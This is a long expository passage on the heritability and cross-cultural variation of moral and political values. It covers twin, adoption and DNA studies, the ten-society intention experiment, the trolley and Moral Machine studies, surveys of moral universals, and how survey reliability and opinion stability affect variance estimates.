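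Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists behind the theory, objected to how Smith and colleagues had measured the foundations. The first of their two surveys had only two questions per foundation. In *Are moral foundations heritable?* (2016), Haidt checked these questions in a dataset of 28,596 people. The average reliability of the scores was .74 with six questions per foundation, but .53 with these two.

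Smith and colleagues defended their short scales by showing that scores from two questions correlated at .73 to .88 with scores from four. Haidt replied that the four questions included the same two. To show the effect of this overlap, he filled four columns with random numbers and found that the average of the first two columns correlated at .74 with the average of all four.

Low reliability makes both kinds of twins look less alike. Suppose the true heritability is 50% and the shared environment has no effect. Researchers would then measure a heritability of about 37% with a reliability of .74, and about 27% with a reliability of .53. In the second case, the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins would fall from .25 to about .13, which a small study can easily miss. Haidt's objection can therefore explain a weak result, but it does not show that the true heritability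 is high. It applies less to the second survey, which used a better set of questions.

Two twin studies with 2,020 participants led Zakharin and Bates (2022) to the opposite conclusion. They estimated a heritability of 49% for what care and fairness have in common, 66% for what loyalty, authority and purity have in common, and 40% for a general concern with morality. These estimates should be higher than those for ordinary questionnaire scores, because an analysis of what several scales have in common leaves out much of the random error in each. The two groups' findings may therefore conflict less than they seem to. Zakharin and Bates also used shortened questionnaires and could not find separate genetic influences on every foundation.

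Studies using other measures of moral judgement also found heritability. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) used moral dilemmas and reported consistent evidence of genetic influence. In 2025, Timothy Bates published a study of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia who completed a scale of utilitarian thinking, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a heritability of 52% for the overall score and little effect of growing up in the same home.

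The scale has two parts. Willingness to help everyone equally, including strangers, was 58% heritable, and willingness to harm some people for a greater good was 42% heritable. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate, so a person's genes may incline them towards one and not the other, and there is no single genetic tendency towards utilitarianism.

### Are identical twins' environments more alike?

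The twin method assumes that identical twins do not experience more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. Critics of twin studies consider this *equal-environments assumption* unrealistic. Identical twins often spend more time together and have more friends in common, and other people confuse them or treat them as a pair. If these shared experiences raised the correlation between identical twins by .10, the formula would overstate heritability by 20 percentage points.

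Similar treatment is a problem for the equal environments assumption when identical twins receive it because they look the same or because people know they are identical, but not when their genes lead them to behave in ways that prompt it. For example, two identical twins who both argue with their teachers, partly for genetic reasons, may receive similar punishments. The method counts this as an effect of genes, which is defensible if "effect" includes indirect effects.

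Kandler, Instinske and Bell found signs that twins influence each other's politics. Fraternal twins tended to be more alike than twins and their other siblings, although both kinds of pair share, on average, half of their varying genes. For authoritarianism, this extra similarity was negligible at 15 but significant among the adult twins. The researchers think twins may talk more about politics with each other and with common friends as they grow up. Their model assumes that this influence adds equally to the similarity of identical and fraternal twins. If identical twins talk to each other more, the model attributes some of the resulting similarity to genes.

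### When genes and upbringing go together

Genes can affect values indirectly, in ways that depend on the society. If a country's religious schools recruited children with good singing voices, genes that improve the voice would also make children more religious, and a twin study would count this as heritability. The effect would disappear if the schools stopped recruiting singers. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath acknowledge a similar possibility in their data, because children's inborn tendencies can provoke reactions from their parents that then shape the children's values.

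Parents can also pass on genes that favour a trait and provide a home that strengthens it, which geneticists call *passive gene–environment correlation*. Authoritarian parents, for example, may pass on a genetic leaning towards authoritarianism and also run a strict household. A study of twins alone would count this effect as shared environment, because it affects identical and fraternal twins equally. Kandler, Instinske and Bell, who also had data from parents, estimated that it accounted for 17% of the variance in authoritarianism after correction for error. Assigning this 17% to either genes or upbringing is arbitrary, since it requires both.

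The same overlap confounds studies that don't account for genes. Kleppesto and colleagues describe a long tradition of research linking harsh parenting to authoritarianism in children. Authoritarian parents are more likely to be harsh and also pass on their genes, so the correlation does not show how much the harshness contributes.

### Adoptive families

Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and upbringing. Children who grow up with their biological parents may resemble them because of either or both. Adopted children can resemble their adoptive parents only because of upbringing, if agencies did not match them to similar families. This comparison does not depend on the equal-environments assumption.

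Willoughby and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30 years old. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021), reports evidence that parents passed on most of seven political attitudes both genetically and non-genetically. Genes had the largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism (views on issues such as legal marijuana). Upbringing most affected egalitarianism and whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. Parents' influence thus lasted well into their children's adulthood, which is evidence against the claim that families matter only through genes.

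Edwards and colleagues used the same families and report that agencies placed the children before their second birthdays. Many of the children came from South Korea, and their adoptive parents had little information by which to choose between them, so their placement was close to random. There was some evidence of matching among the adoptees of European ancestry.

Agencies screen adoptive parents, so adoptive homes probably differ from each other less than homes in general. If so, adoption studies would understate how much of the variance in the whole population is due to upbringing.

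### Evidence from DNA

Researchers can also measure genes directly. *The genetic architecture of economic and political preferences* (2012) estimated how much of the variation in these preferences common DNA differences could explain. If genes matter, strangers who share slightly more DNA should also have slightly more similar preferences, so this kind of estimate compares the two. The pattern of results was consistent with findings for other complex traits.

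Comparing the DNA of strangers can make cultural differences look genetic. People whose ancestors lived in the same valley have similar DNA, but they may also have learned the valley's religion and politics from their parents and neighbours. A DNA variant that is more common there than elsewhere will then predict those views even if it has no effect on them.

Comparing siblings largely removes this problem. Each parent has two copies of almost every stretch of DNA and passes on one of them at random. *Personality Genomics* explains that the genetic differences between siblings are therefore like a random draw. If siblings with a certain variant tend to be more liberal than their brothers and sisters without it, their parents' religion or hometown cannot be the reason.

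Single genetic variants have tiny effects, so researchers combine many of them in a *polygenic score*. They estimate each variant's effect on a trait in a very large sample, multiply it by the number of copies a person has, and add up the results. Edwards and colleagues used scores for performance on intelligence tests and for years of education. Across all the families, the scores predicted all of the study's six political scales, but within families they predicted only greater social liberalism and lower authoritarianism. The other links may have come from differences between families, or the sample of just over 300 families may have been too small to detect them within families.

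In 2026, Rafael Ahlskog reported a study of Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958, using a polygenic score for cognitive performance and twelve questions about economic policy. According to Petrova (2026), in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*, the score had almost no average effect on economic views because two opposite effects offset each other. Twins with higher scores were more left-wing than their siblings in families that were poor compared with their neighbours, but more right-wing in affluent families.

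Ahlskog argues that people who find policy easier to analyse are better at working out which policies serve their own class. To check this, he looked at social issues such as immigration and criminal justice, where class interest is less direct. People with higher scores tended to be less socially conservative, whether their families were rich or poor. This fits his explanation but does not rule out others, such as able children from different classes having different schools or friends.

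The other recent work within families concerns political activity rather than opinions. *The genetics of political participation* (Ahlskog, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) used data on more than 50,000 people in the United States and Sweden. Polygenic scores for health and psychological traits predicted how much people took part in politics, even when the researchers compared members of the same family.

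DNA studies support the claim that genes have some influence on political attitudes, but they do not confirm the 40% from twin studies. Polygenic scores are noisy and capture only a fraction of the genetic influence on a trait. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* (2024) adds that results from siblings are harder to interpret than many researchers have assumed. Siblings can differ in a variant only if at least one parent has two different versions of it. If the variant's effect depends on the family's circumstances, the estimate is an average over families with such a parent and may not hold for other families. In Ahlskog's sample, an average over all families hid effects in both directions.

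### Heritable does not mean fixed

In Ahlskog's results, the same genetic difference moved people to the left or to the right depending on their childhood class, so a genetic influence on politics is not a fixed inclination in either direction. In a country with little class conflict, the same difference might have had no effect on economic views.

Heritability can also vary with political knowledge. *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021) estimated that the heritability of social and political conservatism among twins in Minnesota was 57% overall, 74% for the best-informed fifth and 29% for the less-informed half. The paper's explanation is that political knowledge helps people turn their predispositions into consistent opinions. Alternatively, people who know little about an issue may answer more randomly, which would lower measured heritability even if their predispositions were equally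 strong. Under either explanation, the heritability of people's political views could change if they became more or less informed.

The influence of genes may also depend on age. Kandler, Instinske and Bell cite earlier studies in which genes explained little of the variation in political conservatism among adolescents but a substantial share among adults. They expected the same pattern for authoritarianism and social dominance but found no significant increase in the genetic share between the ages of 15 and 27. Their sample was too small to rule out an increase.

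Heritability also doesn't measure how far the average can move, because a shift that is the same for everyone doesn't change the variance or the correlations between twins.

### Differences between countries

Twin studies cannot show how much values differ between countries. Both twins normally grow up in the same country, so comparing them cannot reveal the effect of anything that influences everyone there equally. Researchers in two countries could each find that respect for tradition has a heritability of 50%, whether average respect for tradition in the two countries was the same or far apart. If the averages did differ, the heritabilities would not show whether genes contributed to the gap. Different schools, laws or histories could account for all of it.

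In the families that Willoughby and colleagues studied, religiousness was among the attitudes on which genes had the largest effects. Religion is also one of the topics on which countries differ most, with around 26% to 34% of the variance lying between countries. Neither result can be inferred from the other, because the first is about differences within a population and the second is about differences between countries. The twin and adoption samples described here come mostly from rich Western countries, such as Germany, Norway, Australia and the United States, so the split between genetic and environmental influences within countries may be different elsewhere.

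We can combine the two kinds of evidence, however, as long as the country share comes from international surveys. Suppose that 10% of the variance in an attitude lies between countries, and that the figures from the 12,000 pairs of twins (40% genes, 18% shared environment and 42% non-shared) hold within each country. Fraternal twins then have a correlation of ½ × 40% + 18% = 38%. As the intraclass correlation is the correlation between two members of the same group, 38% of the variance within a country lies between families. Multiplying by the 90% that lies within countries gives the following division:

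| Where the variance lies | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Between countries | 10% |
| Between families in the same country | 34% |
| Between siblings in the same family, including error | 56% |

### Family resemblance inside "individual" variation

In a survey, 90% of the variation in values would appear as variation within countries. More than a third of that 90% is variation between families, because members of the same family resemble each other. Family predicts people's attitudes much better than the usual survey categories do. Age, sex, education, income and ethnicity together accounted for about 4% of the variance within countries in the surveys that Desmet and colleagues analysed.

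The 34% is a rough figure. It may be too high for ordinary siblings, because twins are alike partly from being the same age. Random error lowers it, by making relatives look less alike than they are. The family share is probably smaller for basic values than for political attitudes. In the study of German children, fraternal twins had an average correlation of only about .17, or roughly .24 after correction for error.

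Adult siblings rarely live together, so the similarity of partners matters more for household decisions. Partners' political values correlate at .58, about the same as the correlation between identical twins in the combined political data. If each couple could set its own policy midway between the partners' preferences, the loss would be about 21% of that under a single national policy. For randomly paired strangers, it would be 50%. Loss here is measured by squared distance, as in the six-person example.

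## Moral judgement experiments in many societies

Surveys and twin studies compare different people's answers to the same question, so views that everyone shares add nothing to the variance. Experimenters can measure some of this agreement by asking each person to judge several cases. If people everywhere think that poisoning a well is worse than breaking a food taboo, we can compare the average gap between their judgements of the two cases with the differences between people.

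### Many people judging many cases

Suppose two people from each of two countries rate how wrong three acts are, from 0 to 10.

| | Breaking a food taboo | Theft | Poisoning a well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (country A) | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben (country A) | 0 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Carla (country B) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| David (country B) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Each rating is the sum of several parts:

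rating = overall average + case + country + person + country × case + person × case + error

The case part is how much worse or milder than average the four people together find the act. The country part is how strict a country's people are in general, and the person part is how strict a person is in general compared with their compatriots. The last two parts before the error are *interactions*, which cover countries and individuals who are unusually strict or lenient about one particular act.

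Ana's rating of 4 for breaking the taboo can be split into six parts. The overall average is 6, and this act is rated 3 points milder than the average act. Ana's country is no stricter than the other, but Ana is 1 point stricter than her country's average. People in her country are 1 point more lenient about this act than the averages for the act and the country would suggest, and Ana is 1 point stricter about it than all the other parts together would suggest. The sum is 6 − 3 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 4.

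We can square each part and add up its squares over all 12 ratings. The total for all the parts is 100, so each part's sum is also its percentage of the total. The case accounts for 72%, the person's general severity for 12%, country × case for 8%, and person × case together with error for 8%. The countries' general severity accounts for nothing, because both countries average 6. Researchers can only separate person × case from error by asking the same people about the same case again.

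A survey that asked these four people only about theft would put 29% of the variance between the countries and miss the 72% altogether.

Only interactions, not differences in general severity, can change the order in which people rank acts. If a court has to decide jointly which crimes deserve the longest sentences, it does not matter that Ana is stricter than Ben, because they rank the three acts in the same order. David ranks them differently, since he thinks theft is no worse than breaking the taboo.

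The share for the case depends a lot on which cases the researchers choose. It falls from 72% to 39% when the poisoned well is left out. Researchers will find a lot of agreement if they mix atrocities with bad manners, and little if they use only hard dilemmas. Psychologists who use the same design to separate shared from private taste in faces can sample faces from a real population. Nobody has a list of all moral cases to sample from, so there is no single figure for how much of morality people share.

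### Intentions and excuses in ten societies

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) gives variances from which we can work out most of these parts. The researchers interviewed 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies, such as the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

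Each person heard four stories, about hitting someone, poisoning a village well, theft and breaking a food taboo. In two, the character acted on purpose or had a motive, and in the other two, they acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. People then rated how bad the act was, whether the character deserved punishment and what others would think of the character.

A second set of stories was only about hitting, and most included a possible excuse. The character was defending himself, needed to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire, had a history of mental illness, mistook a playful fight for a real one, or believed that hitting weak people helps them by toughening them up.

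The table converts the published variances into shares. It counts the character's intent as part of the case and includes the fixed amount of error that this type of statistical model assumes.

| Part | Intentions | Excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 22% | 34% |
| Society's general severity | 13% | 4% |
| Person's general severity | 10% | 17% |
| Society × case | 11% | 8% |
| Which of the three questions | 1% | 1% |
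| Person × case and error | 42% | 36% |

These figures are rough because they come from only ten societies and a handful of stories. They show that the same people can look more or less divided by culture depending on what they judge. If we take one story at a time, as a survey would, about 32% of the variance lies between societies in the first set and 18% in the second. The first figure is about as high as the country share for religion in the large surveys, although these ten societies are much more varied than a typical set of countries.

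Intent affected judgements in most places, but how much varied. On average, it multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 5, with factors of 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba or the people of Yasawa, in Fiji. Most earlier research on intentions took place in Western countries, so psychologists could easily have assumed that people everywhere give intent as much weight as Westerners do.

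People agreed more about some excuses than others. Virtually every society treated self-defence and the need to put out a fire as strong excuses, and none excused someone for believing that hitting people is good for them. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in the two Western samples but did not count as excuses in Yasawa. All ten societies could therefore share a law that excused self-defence, but not one that excused insanity.

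In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings are comparable. He points out that "bad person" or "on purpose" may not mean the same thing in every language. The Yasawans gave all the acts in the first set similarly mild ratings, and he suspects that they thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story was also between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other, and they are known to find stealing from expensive resorts more acceptable than stealing from fellow villagers.

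Clark Barrett, the study's lead author, replied that differences in interpretation might explain some, much or even all of the variation, and that his team had accepted this risk to compare many societies. Pointing to the middle cannot fully explain the Yasawa ratings, because people there gave milder ratings for self-defence and for the fire. But Sperber's objection applies to the society × case share. If Yasawans pictured a different theft from the one in the story, they may not disagree with anyone about the ethics of the theft described.

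### The trolley problem in 42 countries

Small samples limit what anthropologists can learn from each society. Researchers who put dilemmas online get huge samples, but only of people who chose to take part. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Each visitor judged three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, a bystander can divert the trolley to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the other track leads back to the five, but the one worker's body would stop the trolley before it reached them. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it.

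On average across countries, 81% of people would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages differed. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than people in the United States were. Comparing these countries exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is near the top of the Western range and China and Japan are near the bottom of the Asian one.

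The identical order in 42 countries is an order of average answers, so it does not show near-universal agreement among individuals. If we score each answer as 1 or 0, the differences between the three cases account for only about 7% of the variance. Since 81% favour diverting the trolley and 51% favour pushing the man, between 30% and 49% of people must hold the typical view that diverting is right but pushing is wrong. A pattern can therefore appear in every country even if most people in a typical country do not hold the corresponding view.

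Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. This may have raised the levels of approval, and they suggest it as a possible reason so many people would push the man. It is less likely to explain the order of approval across the scenarios. Earlier researchers found the gap between Switch and Footbridge in at least 30 countries, and a survey with random samples of 1,000 people found the smaller gap between Switch and Loop in the United States, China and Russia.

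The differences between countries in acceptance of sacrifice may partly reflect what people are willing to say. Acceptance was higher in countries with more *relational mobility*, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the dilemma. Western experiments have found that people trust someone less if they endorse sacrificing one person for five, and a reputation for coldness does more harm where friendships are hard to replace. People in those countries may hide the opinion that the sacrifice is acceptable, or may never form it. The data cannot distinguish these two explanations, and the correlation comes mostly from differences among a few Asian countries.

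### The Moral Machine

The trolley study was an offshoot of a much larger project on the same website. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when it cannot save everyone. They collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A program drew 12 of the 13 dilemmas in each session from about 26 million combinations of nine factors, such as the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

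Because the program varied the factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, which means people spared the young in roughly three dilemmas out of four.

The best-known result is that 130 countries fall into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories that France once ruled. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The same clusters appeared among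 people who looked only at the pictures and didn't open the text, so translation is unlikely to be the cause.

The clusters show which countries resemble each other, but not how far apart they are. Before clustering, the researchers rescaled each preference to have the same average and spread across countries. This removes whatever all countries share and makes small differences count as much as large ones. On the original scale, the preference for the young ran from roughly 40 to 60 percentage points in most countries. Suppose half of the countries were at 40 and half at 60. People would spare the young in 70% of dilemmas in the first group and 80% in the second, and the difference between the groups would account for about 1.3% of the variance in these choices. Disagreement between individuals would account for only part of the rest, since the dilemmas also differed in the number of victims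 and much else.

The experiment is less informative about individuals than its size suggests. Nearly 500,000 participants gave details such as their age, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these had a sizeable effect, and none divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Awad and colleagues concluded that individual variation was not essential information for policymakers, but they had measured variation between demographic groups, which are also poor predictors of answers in the World Values Survey. Individuals may still differ a great deal, but a session included only two dilemmas designed to test preferences about age, too few to tell a person's settled preference from a passing one.

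Participants were not representative of their countries, and the bias may differ between countries. Where few people are online, visitors to an American university's website are probably less typical of their compatriots and more like visitors from elsewhere, which would make countries look more similar than they are. But countries that were culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also tended to be closer to it in the Moral Machine (a correlation of 0.49), so the responses do reflect some real differences.

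Wide agreement also does not settle what a rule should be. A German ethics commission decided in 2017 that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age, although the preference for sparing the young was among the strongest in the worldwide data. Participants also tended to spare executives rather than homeless people.

### Generosity, trust and revenge

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of volunteers by adding 12 questions to the Gallup World Poll in 76 countries, with samples weighted to represent each population. They chose the questions that best predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. The last column of the table shows the country shares corrected for random error, assuming the measures have a reliability of 0.5 to 0.6.

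| Trait | What people were asked | Between countries | Corrected for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate, and how willing they are to give to good causes | 12.3% | 20–25% |
| Positive reciprocity | How valuable a present they would give a stranger who helped them, and how willing they are to return favours | 12.0% | 20–24% |
| Trust | Whether they assume that people have only the best intentions | 8.2% | 14–16% |
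| Negative reciprocity | How willing they are to take revenge and to punish unfairness | 7.0% | 12–14% |

The corrected shares are probably somewhat too high for the traits measured with several questions, because reliabilities of 0.5 to 0.6 are typical of single questions, and averages of several are more reliable. Even with these shares, most of the variation in all four traits lies within countries. These results from practical choices are close to those from questionnaires about values, so the low country shares in surveys are not just a result of asking about abstract ideals.

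Countries with more altruistic people also tended to have more people who repay favours, with a correlation of 0.71 between the country averages. But a country's altruism was almost unrelated to how readily its people take revenge (−0.13), so countries cannot be ranked on a single scale from kind to harsh.

### Are any moral values universal?

The experiments used cases written by Western researchers. Anthropologists have also spent more than a century describing what other societies praise and condemn. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched these descriptions for values that every society shares. They started from a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, respect for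 superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respect for property.

To test this, they used an ethnographic archive's sample of 60 societies, selected to represent the world's cultures. They read 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and related topics and found 962 instances in which a paragraph presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of these, the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people, who admired open theft as a show of dominance. Most of the seven values appeared in most societies, ranging from bravery in 53% to property in 90%, and they were equally common in all regions. Fairness appeared in only nine societies (15%).

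Some of the other 51 societies may value fairness too, despite the low figure. Societies with more text in the archive had more of the seven values, so some values are probably missing only because ethnographers didn't write about them.

The method favoured positive results, which makes the figure of 961 out of 962 less impressive. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as evidence that the society approved of it. These are the ethnographers' words, and they already contain a judgement. "Theft", for instance, means taking something wrongfully, so it would be strange for an English-speaking author to report that a society has nothing against it. Two proponents of the theory did the first round of coding, although a third person who did not know the hypothesis then checked the relevant paragraphs.

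Ethnographers can also disagree about the same society. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) quotes one who reported that the Navajo believe every debt must be repaid, and another who found that they had no concept of a moral obligation to return a gift. Ethnographers who talk to different people, or ask in different ways, can reach different conclusions about a society's morality. Even a perfect ethnography normally describes what a society approves of and leaves out how many of its members dissent. In a comment printed with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who think that family ties have no special moral weight. A survey would record views like theirs, which a summary of their society's morality would leave out.

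Alfano and colleagues used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words for each of the seven values, such as "gallant" for heroism, and counted how often these words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Differences between regions were small, accounting for 0.4% to 5.5% of the variation in word use. This is weak evidence of agreement, because most paragraphs contained none of the words on a typical list, and a word can occur in a passage that does not praise the behaviour.

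The computer's results also matched the human readers' poorly. Among the paragraphs from the original 60 societies, it flagged 579 as approving of family values. The readers had found only 138, and the computer flagged 110 of those. The larger study therefore covers many more societies, but with little certainty about each one.

The study's most useful contribution may be the exceptions the researchers found by reading some of the paragraphs. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and some Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between values, in which courage outweighs property. This interpretation fits the cattle raids, but it works less well for the !Kung of southern Africa. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, so one of the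 seven values, courage, seems to be missing, at least in its warlike form. If every exception counts as a conflict between values on the list, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory.

Other critics think the list is too short. Bloom points out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that hitting someone without reason is wrong in any society. In their reply, Curry and colleagues predict that people judge harm by whether it undermines cooperation, and so approve of punishment and self-defence. The ten-society experiment's results on self-defence fit this prediction, but they fit Bloom's view equally well, since participants judged hitting someone to be wrong unless there was an excuse. Because a search for seven values cannot reveal others, *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* started instead from traditional societies'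 own lists of acts that bring divine punishment.

### The same values in a different order

Even if every society approved of all seven behaviours, they could still disagree about nearly every hard decision. Seven values can conflict in 21 pairs and be ranked in 5,040 ways, all compatible with the same list. The archive contains little evidence about which rankings people use. Curry and colleagues found 962 instances of approval or disapproval, but only 18 further cases of two values in conflict, half of them between family and group. They acknowledge that they could not measure how strongly people held each value or how people settled such conflicts. Their impression was that family came before group in some societies and after it in others.

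The philosopher David Wong, who also commented on the study, gives an example from Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father. Both men valued family and justice, and their ratings of each in a survey would have shown no disagreement.

As with family in the surveys, people can agree that a value is important but disagree on what it requires. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe in their comment an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another, and the two then had to share the earnings. The player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer, so each preferred the division that paid them more.

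Such conflicts also arise within a single person. An ethnographer quoted by Alfano and colleagues wrote that Montenegrin tribes were torn over blood feuds, badly wanting peace but also deeply respecting a clan that refused to give up its revenge. Someone who feels both ways might answer a question about revenge differently from one month to the next.

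## Asking the same people again

Suppose someone rates the importance of revenge at 8 out of 10, while the average in their country is 6. They may care more about revenge than their compatriots do, or they may have quarrelled with a neighbour that morning or misread the scale. A single answer can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have to ask again.

Most surveys of values ask each person only once, so chance fluctuations in people's answers count as variation within countries. These fluctuations largely cancel out in country averages, so an ICC based on single answers is usually too low.

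### Correcting the country share

Imagine that 10% of the variance in answers lies between countries and 90% within them, and that random error makes up 40 of those 90 points. The real variance is then only 60 points, with 10 between countries and 50 within them. The country share rises from 10% to 10/60, or 17%, and the share within countries falls from 90% to 83%. *Reliability* is the share of the variance that is not random error, here 60%, so the general rule is:

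corrected country share = observed country share / reliability

The correction can also change how topics compare. In the survey of students in 30 countries, the country share was 34% for religion and 8% for Schwartz's basic values. If reliability were 0.9 for religion and 0.5 for values, the corrected shares would be 38% and 16%. The share for religion would then be a little over twice the share for values, instead of about four times.

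The rule assumes that errors cancel out within each country. In the Netherlands, this held for some values but not for others. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questionnaires that Dutch people answered in 2012 and 2013. All three put benevolence first and stimulation near the bottom, so errors in individual answers hardly affected these rankings. But self-direction came second in one questionnaire and fifth in the other two, largely because only that one asked about making one's own decisions and being free. A larger sample would not have removed this difference.

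Response styles cause a similar problem if they differ between countries. If people in one country tend to choose high numbers, that country's average will be too high no matter how many of them take part. If response styles produced 4 of the 10 points between countries, the true country share would be 6/56, or 11%, but the formula would still give 17%. Response styles can also hide real differences. Interviewing people again does not help, because they have the same response styles in the next interview.

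Smallenbroek and colleagues used a common remedy, subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. The results show which values the person puts first, whether or not they tend to give high ratings. But the subtraction also removes any real tendency to care more about everything.

### Are political answers random?

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many citizens have no real opinions on political issues and answer survey questions almost as if tossing a coin. If he was right, an aggregation rule would often combine noise. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people with stable opinions can still give unstable answers if the questions measure those opinions badly. Others think people have conflicting thoughts about most issues and answer with whichever comes to mind first.

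*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimated how much of the variation in people's answers to policy questions is stable. It used a January 2014 survey of 1,137 Americans, 513 of whom answered the same questions again in late February. On average, people's positions on a single left-right dimension accounted for 14% of the variance, stable opinions that this dimension could not predict for 42%, and instability for 45%. Converse was right that answers are very unstable, but more than half of the variation was stable.

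Opinions on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable, and those on trade unions were the least stable. Instability accounted for 51% of the variation among people who knew less about politics, compared with 38% among those who knew more.

People were also more consistent about which way they wanted policy to move than about how far. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the answers into three options (left of current policy, current policy and right of it), the share due to ideology rose from 14% to 20%, and the share due to instability fell by the same amount. A vote on whether to raise a tax may therefore be less noisy than an average of the exact rates people name.

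Other estimates of error are lower. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* attributes 23% of the variance in answers to random error and 76% to people's actual positions. If we assume that the 45% and 23% estimates both apply to the variance within each country, we can use each to correct a country share of 10%. Instability of 45% within countries is about 40% of the total variance, as in the example above, so the corrected country share is 17%. With an error of 23%, it is 13%. In both cases, more than four fifths of the real variance is still within countries.

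### Averaging many questions

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, answered Converse by averaging people's responses to many similar questions. This removed much of the error, and the averages were far more stable than single answers. If any two answers have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average of k answers is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, the reliability is 0.30 for one question, 0.68 for five and 0.90 for twenty.

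But averaging across issues also removes real opinions. Lauderdale and colleagues found that three quarters of the stable variation on a typical issue was specific to that issue. Someone may lean left in general and still firmly want less immigration. An average over twenty issues would measure their general leaning well but predict their view on immigration poorly. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* finds that such combinations of opinions are also widespread in Britain and affect people's political choices. An aggregation rule that used only left-right positions would therefore have reliable data but ignore much of what people want.

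### Do people change their minds for good?

Two interviews are not enough to distinguish random error in people's answers from real change in their views, but a third can help. Random error lowers the correlation between any two interviews equally, while real change lowers it more when the interviews are further apart. Suppose that answers have a reliability of 0.6. If nobody's views change, answers from any two interviews correlate at 0.60. If people's real views drift, with a correlation of 0.9 from one interview to the next, their answers correlate at 0.54 between successive interviews and at 0.49 between the first and third.

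Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this idea to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. They compared two theories. In the *settled dispositions model*, people move away from a fixed position and then return to it. In the *active updating model*, their changes last and become the starting point for later ones.

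One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had settled views, about half would have departed from their usual answer in the first interview and the other half in the second, so about 129 would have kept their new answer in the third. 147 people did, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had made a lasting change.

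That number is probably too low, because the expected 129 assumes that nobody changed for good and so already includes half of those who did. If x people made a lasting change and half of the others kept their new answer by chance, then x + (257 − x)/2 = 147, and x is 37. This is still only 1.6% of the sample, and it still means that most people who gave a new answer had not permanently changed their minds.

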